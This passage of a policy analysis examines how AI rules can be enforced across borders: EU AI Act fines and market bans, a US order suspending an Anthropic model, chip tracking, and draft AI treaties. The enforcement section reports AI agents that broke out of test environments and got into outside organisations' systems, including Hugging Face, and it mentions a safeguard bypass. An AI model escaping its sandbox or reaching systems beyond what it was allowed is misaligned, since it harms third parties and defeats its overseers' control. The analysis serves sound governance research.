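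All of this depends on a model reaching the market, which is a problem for the evaluator rule. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on sale. The EU could change the law to bar developers from selling a model in Europe unless a licensed evaluator had approved its training run. That would put pressure on a developer before the run begins. But a developer that wanted the model only for its own research could still train it without approval and never offer it in Europe.

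### The price of a fine and the price of leaving

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Take an invented developer with a turnover of €50 billion. Its maximum fine is €1.5 billion. Suppose it is tempted to release a model without a proper risk assessment, and it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the Commission will fine it. Its expected fine is

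0.2 × €1.5 billion = €300 million

and that assumes the Commission goes all the way to the maximum. If a proper assessment would delay the release by two months and cost €500 million in lost profit, breaking the law looks cheaper. The chance of a maximum fine would have to be above one in three to change the answer, or above two in three if the developer expected to pay only half the maximum.

Losing the EU market would cost the developer much more than a fine. Suppose it makes a fifth of its sales there, or €10 billion a year, and keeps 60 percent of that after paying to serve those customers. A one-year ban would then cost it €6 billion, four times the maximum fine. Even a 5 percent chance of a ban has an expected cost of €300 million, the same as the 20 percent chance of a maximum fine.

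The same €6 billion limits what the EU can demand. If obeying European law cost the developer more than that each year, for example because it had to slow its work worldwide, it would do better to leave. A threat to ban the model may also not be very believable, because the developer knows the Commission has to consider the European hospitals and businesses that rely on the model.

A fine is easier to collect, at least from a company with European bank accounts and customers, because courts in the member states can enforce it. American courts have traditionally refused to collect other countries' fines and penalties, so a developer with no assets in Europe could probably ignore the fine if it was willing to stay out of Europe.

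### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A developer that ignores such a request, or gives misleading answers, can be fined up to the same 3 percent.

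Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were a harder test. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office thought the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

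On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO, Virkkunen said the companies did report incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If she is right, a duty to report incidents will miss some of the worst ones, however large the fine for failing to report.

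In December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Those requests were the only known enforcement against the two developers four months after the powers took effect.

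Any case over the incidents will probably depend on the research exemption. Constantin reports that lawyers think it excludes testing from the act. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would be fairly strong if the model was already on sale in Europe when its agents escaped. It would be much weaker for an unreleased model, even though an unreleased model can do just as much damage to somebody else's network.

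The AI Office may also be short of people. Agence Europe reported, before the enforcement powers took effect, that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the policy group Pour Demain thinks the Office needs at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the same group complains that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wants the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and test results.

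The EU also faces American pressure. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. He thinks extraterritorial technology rules worked in the past partly because they attracted little attention.

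### Whether European rules follow the model elsewhere

A European rule can protect people in other countries if developers find it easier to follow the rule everywhere than to keep a separate version of their product for Europe. This is called the Brussels effect, and the EU's data protection law is the usual example. Companies had to rebuild their systems for storing and processing personal data, and then had little reason to run weaker ones elsewhere.

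Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether this works for AI. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to its European customers, which costs little because building the model is the expensive part. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would cost too much.

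Both could be right about different duties. A training-data summary is a document, and a developer loses little by keeping separate documents for different countries. Training a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons changes the model itself, and it's hard to see why a company would pay to undo that for customers in Brazil. Checks on who can use the model fall in between, because the company can switch them on and off by country. The EU therefore has the most influence abroad where it requires changes to the model, but those duties also cost developers the most.

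### American state laws

An American state doesn't have to reach across a border to regulate the developers based there. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, summarises the main laws:

| State | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | January 2026 |
| New York | Takes effect as the RAISE Act, also aimed at frontier developers | January 2027 |
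| Illinois | Annual independent audits of compliance | From 2028 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in California, so the state can sue them and collect a judgment there. But its law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which would be about ten minutes' revenue for the hypothetical developer. The audits in Illinois may do more, because an outsider will check whether a company is complying. None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before training.

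Developers will also have to classify the same incident under different definitions. According to a comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues, California's "critical safety incidents" have no direct European counterpart. Congress could replace the state laws with a single federal one. Several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports and evaluation before release, but Tam notes that none has passed.

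### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government directed the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the Commerce Department used its national security export controls. This was the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

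CMOtech reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to tell foreign nationals from other users. The directive gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

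The United States could easily justify its jurisdiction without the effects ground, because it was regulating an American company on American soil. The order was also very effective. A single letter took a frontier model away from users worldwide on the same day, while the AI Office has spent months asking questions.

For users abroad, though, it was close to the worst case for predictability. No published rule set out which models the government might restrict, what would trigger a restriction or how long it would last. A hospital in C that built a security tool on Fable 5 on the Thursday would have found it broken by the weekend. Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that existing sessions ended in errors and requests from other companies' software stopped working. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the pause had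 affected customers in Britain and raised the issue of technological sovereignty.

Restoring access after 18 days only partly repaired this. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted that the US government still had no set process for approving frontier models. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. A careful foreign customer would now keep a second supplier ready, preferably one outside the United States, which costs money even if Washington never sends another letter.

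A real danger might not leave time for hearings before an order like this one. For the same reason, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, but it must at least base its decision on an apparent breach of a published law. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set out in statute. The company had an obvious interest in complaining, but foreign users would also benefit from such a process, especially if officials had to give reasons soon after an emergency order.

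### A joint market with conditions

A small country has little leverage by itself. If the invented developer makes 1 percent of its sales there, it keeps about €300 million a year from that market, and it would leave rather than obey a rule that costs more than that. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members jointly make access to their combined markets conditional on mandatory testing before release and independent audits. These countries would also share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on a safety agenda in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

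If the group accounted for 35 percent of the hypothetical developer's sales, leaving the group's markets would cost it €10.5 billion a year in sales, compared with €6 billion for leaving only the EU market. The developer would therefore accept considerably more expensive rules before it left. It would also need only one set of tests, which might cost less than six different national ones.

The group would have trouble keeping its members to a common policy, as such groups usually do. If five members kept out an untested model and the sixth let it in, companies in the sixth would get the better model first. The members would need to agree beforehand on who decides that a developer has failed. Otherwise, each government would face pressure to exempt its own banks and factories.

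They would also have few existing powers to build on. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues sampled, only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and almost no evaluation body has the power to act on its findings. An institute in Seoul or Tokyo that found a model dangerous might have to refer the finding to another authority. Giving these bodies the power to block a sale would require legislation in each country, but not an international treaty.

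### Whether selling in a market amounts to consent

Critics of extraterritorial law object that it binds people who never agreed to it. American voters didn't elect the European Commission, and Indian voters will have no say in future American restrictions. The usual reply is that nobody has to sell in Europe. A Chinese toy maker that exports to France follows French safety standards, and hardly anyone considers this disrespectful to China.

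The reply works fairly well for a large AI developer, because companies do sometimes stay out of a market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Meta continued to do business without releasing those models there.

The argument from consent gets weaker as the market gets bigger. A company can realistically give up 20 percent of its sales, but it has very little choice if it would lose 70 percent. LaForge and Orr's proposal needs a large group to have leverage, so the more effective it is, the less its defenders can rely on the developer's consent. Foreign customers' consent is limited in a similar way. The users who lost Fable 5 had chosen an American supplier, but they had few alternatives because only a few companies make models that capable.

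Consent is also the wrong basis for some of the people these rules affect. A student in Ohio who never entered the European market may get a slower or more restricted model because its developer built a single version to comply with EU rules. Her government can still object or pass different rules, and the developer could make a different version for the US. A patient in C who is exposed to the risks of an untested model hasn't consented either, and his government can do less about it.

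A better defence of these laws is based on territory. The EU may decide what companies can sell to hospitals in Europe because it is responsible for the people in those hospitals, whether or not a developer agrees. This justifies requiring tests of any model on sale in Europe, even if the tests take place in California, but it doesn't easily justify demanding that a developer stop training a different model that it will never sell in Europe as a condition of selling the first.

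The World Trade Organization has ruled on a similar demand. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that didn't make their fishing boats protect sea turtles, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. In 1998 the organisation's appeal judges accepted that a country could, in principle, restrict imports because of how foreigners caught the shrimp. However, they ruled that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, because it had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with these four, and had insisted on essentially its own methods. The judges upheld a revised version in 2001, after the United States had made the rules more flexible and tried in good faith to negotiate.

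The shrimp case suggests how a group of middle powers could make its conditions easier to defend. The group could invite the United States and China to negotiate before closing its market, apply the same tests to its own developers, and accept American or Chinese evaluations that are as strict as its own. The case isn't a direct precedent, because AI models are mostly services, which a separate trade agreement covers.

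## Enforcement between states

A government can pressure a foreign developer through its own market, but it has much less leverage over another government. Suppose state A ratifies the evaluator rule and then lets its largest developer start a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP without approval. To enforce the rule against A, the other parties have to detect the run, get someone to judge that it broke the treaty, and leave A worse off than if it had complied.

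The chances multiply, so one weak part can ruin the rest. If *p* is the chance of detecting the run, *q* the chance that detection leads to a finding against A, and *L* the loss that the others then impose, A can expect to lose

p × q × L

In an invented example, the run is worth 10 units to A, *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.5 and *L* is 20. A's expected loss is 8, so A gains by cheating. Perfect detection would raise the loss only to 10, leaving A indifferent. Raising *q* to 0.8 instead would raise the loss to 12.8, so in this example improving the court deters A more than improving satellite detection.

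### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take, within limits, to make another state stop breaking the law. In 1978, for example, France refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on its flights from the West Coast to Paris. The United States responded by ordering Air France's flights to Los Angeles suspended, which would normally have broken the two countries' aviation agreement. Arbitrators accepted the order as proportionate.

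The International Law Commission (2001) set out the limits on countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility and the accompanying commentary. A state may take countermeasures only against the state that broke the law, and only to make it comply or repair the damage, not to punish it. Countermeasures may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and they must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. A state that takes countermeasures and turns out to be wrong about the breach has itself broken the law.

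These limits make the evaluator rule harder to enforce. If B responded to A's unapproved run in the most obvious way, by letting its own developers skip the evaluators too, it would also breach its duty to C. The commission says that a countermeasure against one state doesn't excuse a breach of a duty owed to another. B's response would also expose C's hospitals to a second unchecked model. B should instead suspend something it owes only to A, such as landing rights or a promise to share chips.

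If D did not join the treaty, B can take countermeasures only if D has neglected its general duty to prevent harm. B can still take unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call retorsion. For example, it can withdraw voluntary aid or stop selling D something it never agreed to sell.

If a model from A damages C's hospitals, C has the best claim to take countermeasures, but it may have little it could withhold that would matter to A. The commission left open whether other states may take countermeasures on an injured state's behalf, calling such cases "controversial" and the practice "embryonic".

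### Exclusion from shared benefits

Sceptics have long argued that international law isn't really law, because no police enforce it. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) reply that plenty of legal systems have managed without police. Medieval Iceland had courts but no officials to carry out their judgments. A court could declare a man an outlaw, and his neighbours then had to refuse him food and shelter, which was a serious threat in a harsh climate.

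They call this method "outcasting", which means denying a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation and membership. States regularly use it on one another, in areas from trade to postal services. The benefits they deny need not be related to the broken rule. A government can't sensibly respond to the release of ozone-depleting chemicals by releasing more of them, so the Montreal Protocol lets its members cut off trade in them. The same reasoning applies to B's response to A's training run.

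Members of a treaty on trade in endangered species must turn away any listed animal or plant that arrives without the right papers. A country outside the treaty can still trade with them, but only with equivalent papers. Hathaway and Shapiro think this kind of exclusion works without a prior court ruling because the standards are public, clear and technical, so a customs officer can apply them. This is a good argument for a numerical threshold in an AI treaty, even if the number is a poor measure of danger. Members could refuse to sell chips to any data centre that lacks a certificate showing that an evaluator approves its large runs, whether or not its government has joined the treaty.

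Exclusion also has limits, most of which Hathaway and Shapiro admit. It doesn't work on a state that has few benefits left to lose, such as their example of Burma under military rule. Like all enforcement, it depends on detection. An outcast can also ignore it if nobody is prepared to use force. Opinio Juris' *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro’s Outcasting* (2011) objects that the theory still assumes sovereignty as the foundation of international law. That is a fair description, since states do the excluding, but it is a minor defect when the question is whether a rule about training runs would change A's behaviour.

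### Nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and ozone

Negotiators of an AI treaty would probably look first at three existing systems, which have quite different strengths.

| | Detecting a breach | Judging it | Making it costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspects declared nuclear material; can ask to visit other sites | Its board can find a state in breach | Refers the case to the UN Security Council |
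| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Inspects declared sites; members can demand short-notice inspections elsewhere | Members vote; since 2018 its investigators can also name attackers | Can suspend a member's rights and refer the case to the UN |
| Montreal Protocol | Members report their own figures; scientists measure the air | Members decide together | Members may not trade controlled chemicals with outsiders, and can suspend a violator's trading rights |

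The nuclear agency detected North Korea's first known breach but failed to stop it. In 1992 North Korea told the agency it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. The inspectors' samples indicated it had done so several times. The agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council. The council asked North Korea to comply and imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 to 2002 in return for fuel oil and promised reactors. But the council imposed its first broad sanctions only in October 2006, after a nuclear test. In the terms used above, *p* and *q* were high and *L* was close to zero.

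Syria is a partial success for the chemical weapons body. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the treaty and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. The pressure came from a threat of force, so it's hard to credit the treaty's own penalties with this result. Syria also hadn't given everything up. In 2020 the organisation's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights, which probably mattered little to a government that was bombing its own cities.

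The treaty's strongest tool is the right of any member to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which the other member can't refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no state has ever used this right. Governments may fear the embarrassment of an inspection that finds nothing, or a demand to inspect their own sites in return. If an AI treaty relied on a similar right, states might not use it either.

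The ozone treaty's trade ban worked better. South Korea was expanding its production of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, when members began to close their markets to non-members. Staying out would have put its exports at risk, and it joined in 1992. Developing countries had other reasons to join, since they also got longer deadlines and could apply for money, so nobody can say exactly how much the ban contributed. But every UN member eventually joined the ozone treaty, which is not true of either weapons treaty.

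Detection was also easier, because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air, wherever they came from, whereas training runs can't be detected that way. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action.

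### Whether enforcement clauses work

Three cases are too few to show whether enforcement clauses work in general. The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not. An enforcement mechanism was the only design choice that showed potential to improve treaties outside trade and finance.

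This finding is a reason to take enforcement seriously, but it doesn't prove that adding a penalty clause will rescue a weak treaty. States may accept such clauses mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case the treaties would have done well anyway. The 224 studies also cover a tiny part of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, and researchers chose which treaties to study. The review found that successful treaties seem to work through social pressure and changing norms more than through long legal processes.

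Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes's *On Compliance* (1993) argues that punishment is mostly the wrong way to get states to follow treaties. In its account, states negotiate treaties that suit them, and their officials then follow the rules partly out of habit. When a state does break a rule, the usual reasons are that the text is ambiguous, that the state lacks the money or skill to comply, or that the changes take longer than expected. It recommends responding with reporting, technical help and discussion rather than sanctions, which cost the states that impose them a lot and which governments apply inconsistently.

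George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance might not be good news, because states easily obey a treaty that requires little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise do. A deeper treaty gives states more reason to cheat, so it needs a larger penalty for cheating.

The earlier formula shows why. If *p* stays at 0.8 and *q* at 0.5, A faces a 40 percent chance of detection and a finding against it. Cheating on a shallow version of the evaluator rule, which only requires developers to report their runs afterwards, might be worth 1 unit to A, and any penalty above 2.5 would deter it. If cheating on the full rule is worth 10, the penalty has to be above 25. A record of good behaviour under the shallow rule would therefore be very weak evidence that A would comply with the full one.

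The two sides disagree mostly about why states break rules, and for AI the answer depends on the state. The United States and China have the skill to stop an unapproved training run. If either allowed one, it would probably be because it wanted the model, so Downs and his co-authors have the stronger argument there. A small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre might not know what is running inside. Sending it engineers would be more useful than cutting off its chips. A dispute over whether a developer's safeguards were "adequate" would also call for discussion before punishment.

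The other members of the ozone treaty combined the two approaches after Russia announced in 1995 that it couldn't meet the deadline for phasing out CFCs. They restricted its exports of the chemicals and supported financial help for its phase-out. Donors later paid to close the Russian plants, and production ended in 2000. This worked partly because Russia was short of money and had little interest in continuing to make CFCs. A government that believes frontier AI will decide the next war would be much harder to persuade with money.

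Heavy penalties can also deter states from joining a treaty. A government may refuse to join if it expects to break a rule or fears being falsely accused of breaking one.

### Checking chips, data centres and research

Most of the technical work on enforcing AI agreements is about detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the job into keeping known facilities within the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to known facilities, and finding undeclared facilities.

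Governments can probably monitor known data centres and new chips. Inspectors at a known data centre can use cameras, measure its power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared training job to check the results. If doubts remain, they can have the power cut off. New chips are traceable because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

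These fallbacks are reliable but very disruptive. No government will lightly switch off a data centre that also runs its banks' software, and A may doubt that anyone would do it. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's work or what should happen after somebody detects a violation. So even complete technical success would settle *p* but leave *q* and *L* open.

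They are much less confident about finding undeclared facilities. According to Epoch AI figures they cite, companies had made 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million could be traced to an owner through public sources. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house about 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

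Some proposals would also restrict research, because better methods keep shrinking the training run needed for a given model. Research is the hardest thing to check. Scher lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, auditors inside companies and automated code review. He says that some aren't ready to use and that others may prove undesirable.

Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers are easier to count, and he puts the number who matter at perhaps tens of thousands. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls that figure speculative, and it assumes that people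 do the work, whereas he expects AI systems to do much of it by the time any treaty takes effect. AI systems are easier to copy and hide than people, though governments could monitor them with fewer privacy objections.

Whistleblowers might be the most useful of the 28, since a secret project needs staff who know about it. The US securities regulator pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer in an authoritarian state would risk much more than a career, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whole families.

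### The point at which enforcement breaks

Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold, or an equivalent measure, at which the policy stops being effective at its particular task. Finding hidden sites fails first. Monitoring a known data centre doesn't fail at any particular threshold, because inspectors check every chip there, but the total cost of monitoring rises as the rules cover more sites.

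The paper measures a site's size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment usually makes it visible from space. Smaller data centres start to look like ordinary buildings, and there are far more candidates to check. The paper cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. It concludes that if a state is deliberately hiding a site, one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

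The figure of 10,000 comes from a single public study, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites. But it allows a rough test of the evaluator rule. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40 percent of full speed would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. A run at today's threshold would therefore take most of a year unless it used a site that satellites can probably find.

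This problem gets worse if the parties keep the threshold up to date. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, the threshold would be about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. The same 10,000 chips could then finish a run in about eight days, and 1,000 chips could do it in less than three months. The parties can vote to lower the threshold, but that doesn't help them find the smaller buildings where these runs could take place. They would have to choose between a threshold they can enforce and one that still covers the dangerous models.

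According to the paper, if the parties track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. Any they miss would gradually wear out or fall behind newer chips. But every year without tracking adds to the number of chips they would have to search for, so governments would do well to start tracking before they agree on what to prohibit.

### Chip supply as a form of exclusion

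Chips look like an ideal benefit to withhold because frontier developers can't do without them and need new ones every few years, and a few allied countries control the supply. In November 2026, ten of the governments involved signed on to an arrangement that could, with many changes, become a system of exclusion.

Ten members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls protecting "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" a shared endeavour. These include chips and the means of making them, ports, energy and data networks. The signatories want to stop theft, illicit transfers and hostile control,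 and they plan working groups on supply chains, security and other matters.

The declaration contains no duty to refuse anyone chips, no procedure for deciding who has done wrong and no penalty. It doesn't mention training runs or evaluators. Bean defends the wider initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but reports that critics had already called it non-binding and unfocused. Two essential suppliers, the Netherlands and Taiwan, did not sign the declaration. The Netherlands signed the group's earlier declaration in June, and Taiwan takes part without signing, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

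Hathaway and Shapiro's account depends on the outcast having broken a rule and being able to return by obeying it. The San Francisco Declaration meets neither condition. It divides countries into "aligned partners" and everyone else, and China can't become a partner by having its models tested. China has objected, as a rival could be expected to. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA (2026). Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of "blockading the AI supply chain". If the Chinese government expects to be refused chips whatever it does, the refusal gives it no reason to accept evaluators.

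The United States is also using up its leverage. It already bars sales of its best chips to China, and on 16 November it moved to limit Chinese companies' access to chips they rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, as saying that China was ordering few of the second-tier chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. He may be right, but a threat to withhold chips loses force as China learns to make them, and its case is starting to resemble the Burmese one.

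Chip sales could become a real means of enforcement if the suppliers copied the endangered species treaty and sold only to data centres that accepted the same inspections, whether in Shanghai or Texas. This would give China an incentive to comply. It would also require the United States to give up part of its lead, which Bessent described in the same interview as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The US government is very unlikely to agree to that at the moment.

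Exclusion would work better on a smaller hold-out. If D attracts developers by offering cheap electricity and no evaluators, but makes no chips, the suppliers could within months stop its data centres from growing. They would also have to stop D's developers from renting chips elsewhere.

The United States and China have agreed on very little that anyone could enforce. According to Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, neither government could show that the other had broken the agreement, even if it had evidence of what the other had done.

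### Powerful enforcers and equality before the law

Enforcement by states is hard to reconcile with equality before the law. The International Law Commission acknowledges that states can abuse countermeasures and that inequality between states makes such abuse worse. Hathaway and Shapiro say that exclusion favours powerful states, because other members lose more when they cut off a state that contributes a lot.

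The paper's example is the Caribbean state of Antigua, which won a case at the World Trade Organization over American restrictions on internet gambling. The arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend $21 million a year of its obligations to protect American intellectual property, but it had not done so when the paper was written. Although the violation had been detected and judged, Antigua was too dependent on the United States to retaliate. It bought more than half of its imports from the United States and relied on it for regional security.

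A powerful state can also obstruct the judging of disputes. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A losing party can now often avoid a final ruling by appealing, because nobody can hear the appeal.

Defenders of unequal enforcement reasonably argue that it can be better than none. Police forces catch poor offenders more easily than rich ones, but few people think a country should therefore have no police. If chip suppliers stopped an unapproved run in D, patients in C would be safer, whatever happened in A. Hathaway and Shapiro add that exclusion didn't create the inequality between states, and that treaties sometimes reduce it by tying strong and weak states together.

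The police comparison fails if the strongest states are never at risk of enforcement. A rich offender may have better lawyers, but he doesn't run the police force. If the United States both supplied the chips and decided who had forfeited them, the evaluator rule would bind D as law, while A could use it as a tool of foreign policy. Small states would have reason to suspect that the rule existed to protect the leaders' position.

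Enforcement could be less unequal for AI because American chip designers rely on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory, so several middle-sized states control something the United States needs. A treaty could require all suppliers to stop deliveries to any state, including A, once an independent panel found an unapproved run, unless a large majority of the parties voted against it. No supplier would then have to volunteer to act first, and the Dutch or Korean government could respond to American complaints by pointing to its treaty obligation. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, which puts them in much the same position as Antigua, and they may well breach the treaty under that pressure.

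The most credible penalty for a breach by A is therefore that B stops complying too. Arms control between Washington and Moscow has largely worked this way. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that a 1987 treaty prohibited. Russia denied it, no court could rule, and in 2019 the United States withdrew and the treaty ended. Each side could then build the missiles, so both had reason to regret the breach. In an AI treaty, the same threat might deter A quite well. If it failed, however, developers in both countries would be training without evaluators, and C would have had no vote on whether to take that risk.

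## Proposed agreements tested against the three conditions

If the main penalty for one country's cheating is that another country cheats too, third countries are harmed by both. Most designs for an AI treaty therefore rely on a shared institution or on shutting cheats out of markets. So far, governments have mostly offered outlines. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Türkiye proposed a UN convention on AI and Singapore proposed a framework convention, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

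Researchers and campaigners have written more detailed designs, which tend to set far lower limits than the evaluator rule's 10^26 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues list proposed thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models.

### Four designs and their rules

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to stop everyone from building superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement it drafted in November 2025 starts from the view that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that its drafters don't know international law well and that their numbers are guesses.

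The draft requires states to ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. The main limit is a hundredth of the evaluator rule's threshold. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must notify a new International Superintelligence Agency beforehand, hand over the training code and let the agency's staff see the data. The agency has 30 days to respond and can extend that period any number of times. If it doesn't respond in time, the run is approved. It can also order a pause. Developers may do smaller runs without telling anyone.

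The draft also limits hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that the agency monitors. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a developer couldn't easily do a prohibited training run on a cluster within the limit. States must also ban some research that would make models more capable or cheaper to train, and nobody may teach or publish it.

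A council of 15 states supervises the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten members are elected. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so neither the United States nor China can veto them. Leaving would harm a state whatever notice it had to give, because the treaty denies outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them.

Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let training runs above a compute threshold go ahead if they passed audits. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This is the closest of the designs to the evaluator rule. A government that wanted to escape the treaty might cut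 its own institute's budget or replace the director instead of withdrawing.

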